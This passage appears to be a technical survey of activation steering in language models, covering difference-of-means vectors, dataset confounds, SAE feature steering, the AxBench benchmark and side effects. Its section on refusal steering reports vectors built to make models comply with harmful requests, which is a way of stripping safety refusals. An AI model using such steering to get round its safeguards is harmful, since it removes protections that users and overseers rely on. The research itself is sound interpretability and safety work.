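The strength of a vector added at every layer is hard to compare with the strength of a vector added at only one. With a vector at every layer, each new shift adds to the effects of the earlier ones, so a small strength can produce a large change by the end of the model.

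The random strings also limit what the contrast can isolate. "Paris" differs from a random string both in being the right answer and in being a city, so a vector built from such pairs may partly encode "name a city". That would make the model's answers look more like capitals without making them correct.

### What the pairs hold constant

A difference of means contains everything that differs consistently between the two sets, whether or not the researcher intended it. To limit unintended differences, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of the Big Five personality traits, matched within each pair for length, topic and syntax.

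Other pairs differ in more than the intended trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example pair for formality: "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and "Text a friend about how the quarter went". These prompts also differ in medium and audience. If most pairs shared those differences, the vector would push the model towards business email as well as formal language.

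A steering vector can also capture differences in where the examples came from. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write the examples that contain a concept, but they generated the negative examples, which lack it, with the model they planned to steer. The negative examples were also responses to different instructions, drawn from a wider mix of prose, code and mathematics. A difference of means from this data can therefore include GPT-4o mini's writing style and the genre of the instructions. Sharing one set of negative examples across all concepts does save money.

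If the answer showing the behaviour were always labelled B in multiple-choice data, the vector would largely encode a preference for the letter B. Tan and colleagues therefore randomised which letter went with the behaviour.

Randomising the letters does not help if the vector is built by contrasting a model's successes with its failures. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies a task in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. When most failures are in one class, the difference between successes and failures is roughly the difference between the two labels. The resulting vector makes the model favour one answer without improving its reasoning. Switching to a principal component did not help, and entailment accuracy fell to 44.2%.

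The paper lists three possible remedies: balancing the classes within the successes and failures, removing the part of the vector that directly favours particular output words, or adding copies of the examples with the labels swapped. Testing the vector on a different reasoning rule then shows whether anything beyond the label remains.

Some behaviours have no natural opposite to pair with. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) wanted to control how often reasoning models backtrack (abandon one approach and try another). They used GPT-4o to label the passages of 500 reasoning chains by behaviour, then subtracted the average activation over the whole dataset from the average over the backtracking passages.

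This works because the overall average is itself a mixture. If a share $p$ of the data shows the behaviour, then

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{all}} = (1-p)\,(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^+ - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^-)$$

The vector gets shorter but keeps the same direction. Venhoff and colleagues rescale every vector to the length of the average activation, which undoes the shrinkage. The method cannot hold anything else constant, so if models mostly backtrack on hard problems, the vector will contain some trace of difficulty.

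They read activations from each labelled passage and from the token just before it, where the model is about to start backtracking. They avoided the earliest layers, where the vectors mostly reflected the particular words in the passage.

### How many pairs

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly the direction of a difference-of-means vector stabilizes as more pairs are used. For each of 36 multiple-choice datasets, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For most datasets, the similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

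These figures look slightly better than they should because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Still, they are consistent with the common practice of using 100 to 300 pairs. Very small samples are risky. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that with 5 to 30 pairs, chance variation between samples was large enough to hide the effect of changing the prompt format.

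Adding more pairs reduces random noise but doesn't remove consistent confounds. For example, if the formal version in every pair is an email and the informal version isn't, even a thousand pairs will give a stable vector that mixes email format with formality.

### Reliability across datasets and inputs

A steering vector that works on average can still shift the model's answers the wrong way on many inputs. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or attitude to its own goals. For each question, they measured the difference between the model's score for the answer showing the behaviour and its score for the other answer. They repeated this at steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and defined steerability as the slope of this difference against steering strength. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions.

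Braun and colleagues found much the same on 36 of these datasets. At a strength of 1, steering lowered the relative score of the intended answer on about a third of questions, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. A direction unrelated to the behaviour would probably lower that score on about half of the questions, so by this measure the worst vectors are hardly better than random ones.

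A lower score does not always change the answer, because a small push in the wrong direction has no visible effect when the model already gives one option a much higher probability. The figures therefore measure how consistent the push is, and are a weaker guide to how often a user would see a worse response.

Part of the inconsistency comes from the answer format. Although Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters, vectors often worked better when the intended answer had a particular letter or was "Yes". Steering towards B was easier on one corrigibility dataset, and steering towards A was easier on one about self-awareness. This explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Balancing the data keeps a preference for a letter out of the average difference, but the model may still respond more strongly to the vector when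 the intended answer has one letter rather than the other.

Reliability depends more on the dataset than on the model. Tan and colleagues ranked the datasets by steerability in Llama 2 and in Qwen 1.5, and the rankings correlated at 0.77, although the models differ in size and training. The order also largely held when they added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, with correlations of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5. Vectors transferred less well between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently under each. This is a practical problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

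Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict which datasets will work. The first is *directional agreement*, the average cosine similarity between each difference and the final vector. In the invented formality example it is 0.89, and it would fall to 0.72 if the second number in each difference were twice as large. Datasets with high agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

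The second is how well the vector separates the two groups. The researcher projects every activation onto the line through the two averages and computes

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each group's projections. In the best datasets the groups formed tight, separate clusters, and in the worst they overlapped. Both measures use only activations that the researcher has already recorded, so they can reveal a poor dataset before any steering takes place.

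Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model does not represent the behaviour along one consistent direction. Tan and colleagues point out that low-quality examples could produce the same pattern. A dataset that mixes several behaviours under one name could also produce it. The measures do not distinguish between these explanations. They also come from a single model answering multiple-choice questions, so their value for open-ended text is uncertain.

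Braun and colleagues compared seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction and five worked examples. The format made little difference to performance, and none was clearly best. However, the cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Quite different directions can therefore steer about equally well, so a vector that works is not necessarily the only direction for its behaviour.

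### Choosing the examples

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, varied only the data. They built seven difference-of-means vectors for refusal, each from 128 requests paired with refusals in a dataset and 128 paired with helpful answers. They used the vectors to try to make two models comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Each vector's score is the share of requests on which it could produce the intended change, averaged over the harmful and harmless sets.

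Three of the datasets had been used to fine-tune one of the models, Tülu 3. Bodin and colleagues proposed that a model's own fine-tuning data should give the best vectors, because that data shaped its refusals.

| Dataset | Used to fine-tune Tülu 3 | Score on Tülu 3 8B | Score on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
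| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, unused examples | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

The choice of data matters, since the same method scores from 0.73 to 0.99 on one model depending on the dataset. The evidence that a model's own fine-tuning data works better is much weaker. HH-RLHF, an outside dataset, beat two of the three that Tülu 3 had trained on, and the unused part of CoCoNot did as well as the used part. The three fine-tuning datasets may simply be good ones, since their average lead was larger on Llama 3.1 than on Tülu 3, and Llama 3.1 is not known to have trained on any of the seven.

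A prompt also counts as flipped if any of the tested strengths works on it, so a user who has to use one strength for every prompt should expect lower scores.

Companies often keep their fine-tuning data private, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to infer from a model's predictions which examples it had been fine-tuned on. Vectors built from the examples judged most likely to be in that data worked about as well as vectors from random examples on Tülu 3, and worse on Llama 3.1. For now, comparing a few candidate datasets on held-out prompts looks more useful than trying to reconstruct the training data.

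### Vectors learned by gradient descent

A researcher can also train a steering vector directly. Wu and colleagues include a method that starts with a vector $\mathbf{w}$, adds it at every token while the model reads responses containing the concept, and adjusts it by gradient descent to make those responses more probable:

$$\max_{\mathbf{w}} \sum_{t} \log P\left(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \mathbf{x};\ \mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{w}\right)$$

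Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is token $t$ of the response. The model's weights stay fixed. Another version, *preference training*, uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the response with the concept relative to the one without it.

A vector learned by gradient descent goes into the same steering equation as a difference of means. A difference of means records how activations differ when the behaviour is present, including differences that don't affect what the model writes, whereas gradient descent optimises the vector for its effect on the output. Function vectors are similar in that their attention heads are also chosen for their effect on the output, but learning a vector involves no search for individual components.

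Training takes more compute because it needs repeated backward passes through the model. It also has its own confounds, because the vector will pick up any feature that makes the training responses more likely, such as the style of the model that wrote them. Wu and colleagues' strongest learned method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. It was the only steering-vector method in their benchmark that was competitive with prompting.

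### What the vector does in later layers

An added vector could affect an attention head in a later layer by changing the head's *attention pattern*, which determines the earlier tokens it draws on, or by changing the information it passes along from those tokens.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compares three steering vectors for refusal, one made from a difference of means, one by training on the next token and one by preference training. For each vector, the paper traces the circuit, meaning the connections between model components that carry the vector's effect. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90%, and a circuit found with one vector carried most of the effect of the others.

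When Cheng and colleagues steered with the difference of means but held every attention pattern at its unsteered value, performance fell by only 8.83% on average across three models. The vector therefore worked mostly by changing what the heads and MLP layers computed from the tokens, rather than which tokens the heads attended to.

The shared circuit may help explain why vectors with low cosine similarity can steer equally well, as Braun and colleagues found for their seven prompt formats. But Cheng and colleagues studied only one concept, refusal, at one layer in each model, and compared the circuits in only two models. Refusal is also unusually easy to steer, so vectors for less consistent behaviours may not converge on a shared circuit.

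## Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) steering is the second main bottom-up method. It builds the steering vector from learned features, whereas the function-vector method uses attention heads. Researchers train an SAE only once, on unlabelled text, and its dictionary then provides thousands of directions for steering. A difference-of-means vector, by contrast, needs a new set of contrasting examples for every behaviour.

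### Encoding, clamping and decoding

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the residual stream $\mathbf{h}$ into a much longer list of feature activations $\mathbf{z}$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

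The function $\sigma$ sets activations below a threshold to zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Column $f$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $\mathbf{d}_f$, is the direction of feature $f$ in the residual stream. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_0$$

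The second term keeps the list sparse. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used SAEs with about 131,000 features, of which only ten or so were active at a time.

One way to steer is to *clamp* a feature, which means holding its activation at a chosen value $\alpha$:

1. Encode $\mathbf{h}$ to get $\mathbf{z}$, and decode it to get $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$.
2. Record the reconstruction error, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}$.
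3. Replace $z_f$ with $\alpha$ and leave every other activation alone.
4. Decode the edited list and add $\mathbf{e}$ back.

Because only one activation changes, everything else cancels and the result is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (\alpha - z_f)\,\mathbf{d}_f$$

The simpler alternative is to treat the feature's direction as an ordinary steering vector and add $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_f$ at every token. This differs from clamping the feature to $\alpha$ only where the feature is already active. If $\alpha$ is 10, both methods add ten units of the direction on a token where the feature is off. On a token where its activation is already 8, clamping adds two units and addition adds ten. Clamping to zero also removes the feature where it is active without changing other tokens, which subtracting a fixed vector cannot do.

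Step 4 matters because an SAE never reconstructs the residual stream perfectly. If the user passes on the decoder's output without adding the error back, the model loses whatever the SAE failed to capture, even when the steering is weak. Published methods differ on whether to add the error back and on whether to steer by clamping or addition. Wu and colleagues found clamping less effective than addition on Gemma models.

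### What a feature responds to and what it produces

An SAE's features come without names. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues them, publishes descriptions that a language model writes from the texts that activate each feature most. Users can search these descriptions for a concept to steer towards, but the descriptions only cover what activates a feature, and adding the feature's direction may steer the model towards something else.

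*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposed a separate score for each of these roles. Both scores start from the *logit lens*, which converts a feature's direction into token scores the same way the model's final step converts the residual stream. The 20 highest-scoring tokens summarize the feature.

The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear among those 20. The *output score* comes from an intervention. Arad and colleagues gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", amplified the feature strongly, and checked whether any of the 20 tokens became a likely next word:

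$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of the best-placed of the 20 tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

Two features in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models illustrate the difference. One, in layer 8, responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately made the model continue "She saw a" with a mention of a teacher, and amplifying it more produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has "hair" as its top token, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write about a girl in the crowd with messy hair.

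Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of both models. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were common in the last third. Few features scored high on both, and those that did were often poor for steering. For example, amplifying a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write repeatedly about "lenses".

They then steered with the features and counted how many of each feature's 20 tokens appeared per generated text. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 for all features to 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular because the output score is based on the same 20 tokens. A feature that promotes them on one prompt will probably promote them on others. An independent judge of the text gives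 better evidence.

The output score resembles the causal indirect effect used to find function vectors, and it is similarly weak for behaviours that aren't tied to a particular next word. A feature for politeness or caution might change a whole reply without making any one of 20 words much more likely after "In my experience,", so filtering by output score could remove it. Middle-layer features mostly scored low on both measures, and it is hard to tell from the scores alone whether they are useless for steering or have effects that the logit lens misses.

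The calculation takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics card. That is quick for a few candidates, but scoring every feature in a 131,000-feature SAE would take about nine days.

The dictionary may also lack a good feature for the concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four kinds of SAE on synthetic data whose true features were known. Three recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but good reconstruction does not guarantee that a particular concept has its own feature.

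### AxBench

The main evidence against SAE steering comes from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in January 2025. They tested the two- and nine-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 with SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection, using 500 concepts for each layer studied. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE features, so each concept had a feature assigned in advance. These descriptions record what activates a feature, which is the weaker guide to what it will produce, so the advance assignment helps SAEs less than it seems to.

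For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions at a range of strengths. Five of the answers at each strength were used to choose the best strength, and the other five provided the score. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

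The competing methods included a difference of means and ReFT-r1, the learned vector described earlier. Two others involved fine-tuning: LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT, which trains a small edit to its hidden states. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request. These are the scores for the nine-billion-parameter model, out of a maximum of 2:

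| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, assigned | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labels | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Steering with the assigned SAE features worked less well than steering with the difference of means. The gap was clear at layer 20 but very small at layer 31, where neither method worked well. Prompting far outperformed both. SAEs were also uncompetitive in the benchmark's other task, detecting whether a text contains a concept.

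For the version in the last row, Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Choosing features this way made practically no difference to how well they steered the model.

### Filtering the features

Arad and colleagues argued that SAEs had done badly on AxBench because of the features chosen. They reran the test on the nine-billion-parameter model with features filtered by output score.

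| SAE features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement, and the filtered features beat ReFT-r1's original score at layer 31. But the scores had already risen in a rerun before any filtering. The rerun accounts for about three-quarters of the gain at layer 31, while filtering accounts for most of the gain at layer 20.

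Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined the ratings in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over answers, while they averaged each rating over answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one fluent answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but lacks the concept. Both score 0 under AxBench's procedure, but the pair scores 1.2 if the ratings are averaged first. The rerun's figures are therefore not comparable with the original scores for other methods, and can safely be used only to compare filtered with unfiltered features within the rerun.

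Even that comparison is uneven, because the 0.546 is an average over only the concepts whose features passed the filter, whereas the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all concepts. Each concept has just one feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. Filtering identifies features worth trying, but it does not supply a better feature for a concept whose assigned one fails.

### The 2026 rebuttal

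Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from people. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and used the tags their writers had added. For every feature, they measured the share of a post's words on which it was active, and looked for features whose activity best predicted a tag. They scored each match with a version of F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) that adjusts for how common the tag was. They excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

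They then clamped each chosen feature at 20 strengths from 100 to 575 while the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 answered 20 instructions. They selected the strength by cross-validation, repeatedly choosing the best value on some of the answers and scoring it on the rest.

On several forums, the chosen features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference and far above its SAE results, but worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. That training explains why prompting is hard to beat, but someone who only needs the concept in the output has no reason to discount that advantage.

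In one of their examples, the model with an "alcohol" feature clamped was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the reader to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 out of 2. In another, the model with a "China" feature clamped was asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It produced a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because the response did not follow the instruction.

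#### Selection or tuning?

The improvement could have come from better features or from better-tuned strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen credit both, and say that AxBench applied a single strength to all features. That seems to be a misreading, because Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept. The rebuttal's tuning was also done per feature, but it was more thorough, with 20 instructions for each feature instead of ten.

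A control experiment suggests that the extra tuning contributed little. Jørgensen and Hansen applied the same steering and tuning procedure to 100 random features, using their Neuronpedia descriptions, and the scores were close to AxBench's original SAE results. The control used less sparse SAEs than the main experiment, but sparsity made little difference when they tested it separately. Clamping probably contributed little too, since the control also used it.

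Selection therefore explains most of the gain, and it helped in at least two ways, by providing better labels and better features. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the Neuronpedia descriptions, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand and to work into an answer. Even with the old Neuronpedia descriptions, the selected features steered better than random ones. Dropping the output-score filter reduced performance only modestly.

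This is hard to reconcile with AxBench, where choosing features with labelled data did not help at all. The most likely reason is that Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched all the tags and features together and kept the 50 best matches. This let them leave out any tag that no feature represented well. Their result shows that an SAE contains many features that steer well towards a recognisable topic, but it is much weaker evidence about the chance of finding one for a topic the user has already chosen.

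It also complicates the distinction between input and output features. Arad and colleagues conclude that what activates a feature is a poor guide to how well it steers, yet the Stack Exchange features were chosen mainly by what activates them. The kind of activation may matter. The "primary" feature responds to one word, whereas a feature that stays active through much of a post about baseball is tracking the post's subject. Amplifying such a feature could plausibly keep the model on that subject, though neither paper tests this directly.

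The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker than it appears because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the simpler tags, where it might also have improved. LoReFT, another fine-tuning method in AxBench, scored well above LoRA. The only rival method Jørgensen and Hansen tested on the same tags was prompting, which scored higher than SAE steering.

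The method, with selection settings tuned on seven forums at layer 32, also worked on the other four forums and at layer 17. However, it failed on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs, so the result may not carry over to models outside the Gemma family. It is unclear whether the model or the SAEs caused the failure.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that picking the highest-scoring features may not be the best use of labelled data. SAEs often split one concept across several features, and features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. The paper proposes adding these neighbouring features to the selected set.

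### Whether labelled selection is still bottom-up

Steering with sparse autoencoder features is still bottom-up by the definition used so far, even when the features are chosen using labelled data. The vector still comes from individual parts of the model's representation, and the labels are only used to choose which parts. Function vectors also need labelled data, and nobody calls them top-down for that reason.

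The practical case for SAEs is weaker, though, once the user needs labels. Someone with 50 or more labelled posts could build a difference-of-means vector within minutes, without training an SAE or searching its features. Jørgensen and Hansen did not try this on their data, so the rebuttal shows that using labels to select features improves SAE steering, but not that an SAE is the best use of the labels.

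An SAE feature could still do better in that comparison. Choosing from a dictionary limits the result to directions the SAE learned from general text, which may filter out some confounds that a difference of means picks up, such as the posts' length and tone. But this limit is a disadvantage when the dictionary has no close match.

Some commercial tools also combine bottom-up and top-down steering. Auto Steer, from the interpretability company Goodfire, starts from a plain description such as "be funny". It generates examples with and without the behaviour, the same contrast that top-down methods use, then finds a handful of SAE features that distinguish them and optimises a value for each feature.

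### Side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was one of the first systematic studies of the side effects of feature steering. It covered 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. For all 29 features, steering strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy on two tests of general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

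Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 still had unintended effects on other topics. Increasing the strength of a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised gender bias in the model's answers by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9. A user who relied on the feature descriptions would have picked the less effective feature for changing the model's answers on immigration.

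Steering worked better with two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives. Both reduced bias in all nine categories tested, and the multiple-perspectives feature did so without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic found that prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of features, so such effects may not be specific to steering.

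In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), amplifying refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning benchmarks. The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lower scores.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much Auto Steer reduces model performance at its default settings. They asked two Llama models 171 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects and tried to steer the written reasoning to show one of 14 qualities, such as humour, empathy or concision. A language model rated each answer for the target quality and for coherence on five-point scales.

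| Model and measure | No steering | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. It preserved accuracy and coherence, but few side effects would be expected because it barely changed the behaviour, raising the average rating by 0.2 points in the smaller model and 0.02 in the larger one. Auto Steer changed the behaviour more and did far more damage to accuracy and coherence, so the results do not show which method would do less damage for the same change in behaviour.

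Results also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Unsteered answers to academic questions were already professional and analytical, so steering could add little. Humour and empathy were almost absent without steering, and Auto Steer typically raised their scores to between 4 and 5, but with a large loss of accuracy. When steered to be humorous, the smaller model answered only 32.2% of questions correctly. Steering it to be "educational" reduced accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of guessing, while steering it to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%.

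Some of the lost accuracy reflects formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark its final choice in the required way. This happened mostly in incoherent answers. They also tested only one steering strength per behaviour. Anthropic's earlier results suggest that a lower strength might have avoided much of the damage, but it would probably have weakened the humour too.

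## The direct test of function vectors against in-context vectors

Todd and colleagues tested function vectors mainly on tasks with short, definite answers. Liu and colleagues, who introduced in-context vectors, tested theirs on changes such as making text less toxic. Because the tasks differ, the two sets of scores cannot show which method works better. This problem is common. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that researchers mostly test steering methods on datasets specific to each method and often skip the datasets used in earlier work.

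In November 2024, Brumley and colleagues ran both methods on the same tasks. Function vectors did better on every functional task, and in-context vectors did better on both behavioural tasks. The comparison is small, the model is old, and the two methods did not get equal treatment.

### Model, tasks and scoring

The main experiments used the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, a model from 2023. Brumley and colleagues refer to seven tasks but describe six. The four functional tasks were giving a word's antonym, giving a synonym, capitalising a word and naming a country's capital. The two behavioural tasks were detoxification, which meant responding to a toxic sentence with inoffensive text, and sentiment transfer, which meant continuing a negative review in a positive tone.

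For detoxification, GPT-4 found the most toxic sentences in an existing dataset and rewrote each one respectfully, which gave 1,057 pairs. For sentiment transfer, GPT-4 shortened 1,000 one-star Yelp reviews to at most 25 words and then wrote a positive version of each.

The test prompt contained only the word, sentence or review, marked as a question, and a cue for the answer. Liu and colleagues had added the word "Paraphrase" to their prompts, but Brumley and colleagues dropped it so that the wording would not help the steering. The prompt therefore had no instruction to rewrite anything. The scoring did not check whether the output kept the original's subject, so any positive reply to a bad review counted as a success.

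The test scored functional tasks on the first word of the output and behavioural tasks with classifiers. The detoxification scoring was lenient, since an output failed only if the classifier gave it more than a 90% probability of being unsafe.

To measure fluency, they used *generation entropy*, which falls as a text becomes more repetitive. For phrases of $n$ words, the entropy is

$$H_n = -\sum_g p(g) \log p(g)$$

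where $p(g)$ is the share of the output's $n$-word phrases that are the phrase $g$. Generation entropy is a weighted average of $H_2$ and $H_3$. A text that repeats a single word scores zero, and one that repeats a short phrase scores low.

Brumley and colleagues built the function vectors using the original method, with the top 20 heads, and added them at layer 11 of 32. They added the in-context vectors at every layer and reported the best one they found for each task.

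### Results on functional tasks

Both methods generally improved on the unsteered model. Function vectors beat in-context vectors by a clear margin on all four tasks, whether the prompt contained no examples, three examples with shuffled answers, or a natural sentence. The paper tabulates the scores for capitalisation:

| Measure | No steering | Function vector | In-context vector, plain pairs | In-context vector, question-and-answer pairs |
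|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.8% | 97.1% | 25.9% | 66.5% |
| Generation entropy | 3.226 | 3.255 | 3.229 | 3.213 |

The two in-context vectors differ in the format of their demonstrations. A plain pair is a negative and a positive example of the behaviour, such as "apple" and "Apple". In a question-and-answer pair, the word is the question in both examples, and the answer is its capitalised form in one and a random string in the other.

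Brumley and colleagues were surprised that the plain pairs failed, because Liu and colleagues had used in-context vectors to capitalise first letters. The plain pairs probably failed because the test requires the model to answer a question by repeating a word. These pairs differ only in the capital letter, so the vector contains nothing about answering. With question-and-answer pairs, the vector can also capture the difference between repeating the word and writing something unrelated.

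The function vector leads by 71 percentage points in one format and 31 in the other, a large difference for a detail that readers could easily miss in a summary of the results. Neither format made the text noticeably more repetitive, so the accuracy did not come with a loss of fluency.

### Results on behavioural tasks

In the main results, in-context vectors steered better than function vectors on both behavioural tasks. On sentiment transfer, function vectors made positive continuations less common than they were without steering.

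In-context vectors were also inconsistent on sentiment transfer. Two vectors built from the same number of demonstrations and applied at the same strength could have very different effects if the demonstrations differed.

The best format for behavioural tasks was the opposite of the one for capitalisation. Vectors from question-and-answer pairs could wreck the model's language even at small strengths. Brumley and colleagues therefore used plain pairs for the main behavioural results, which gave more fluent text and somewhat weaker steering. An appendix reports what happened with the question-and-answer pairs:

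| Task and measure | No steering | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxification, desired behaviour | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Detoxification, distinct words | 83.2 | 82.1 | 47.4 |
| Detoxification, generation entropy | 3.49 | 3.06 | 2.74 |
| Sentiment transfer, desired behaviour | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |
| Sentiment transfer, distinct words | 97.2 | 96.9 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment transfer, generation entropy | 3.52 | 3.45 | 2.37 |

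The 96.2% and 86.5% figures are best quoted with their fluency scores, because they come from a version of the method that damaged the text so badly that Brumley and colleagues rejected it for their main comparison.

The sample outputs show how bad the damage was. Steered with an in-context vector, the smaller model, Pythia, replied to one toxic sentence by repeating the answer cue on new lines and to another by repeating "However, the law". Neither output is toxic, so a toxicity classifier would probably pass both. Steering sometimes worked as intended. For example, Llama 2-Chat answered a complaint about a car rental firm with praise for its "great deals" and "friendly and knowledgeable staff".

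To avoid giving credit for broken text, Brumley and colleagues graded only outputs with a generation entropy above 2.0. They ignored any in-context vector if they could grade fewer than 60% of its outputs. Of the four sample outputs in the paper, only the one about car rental would have received a grade.

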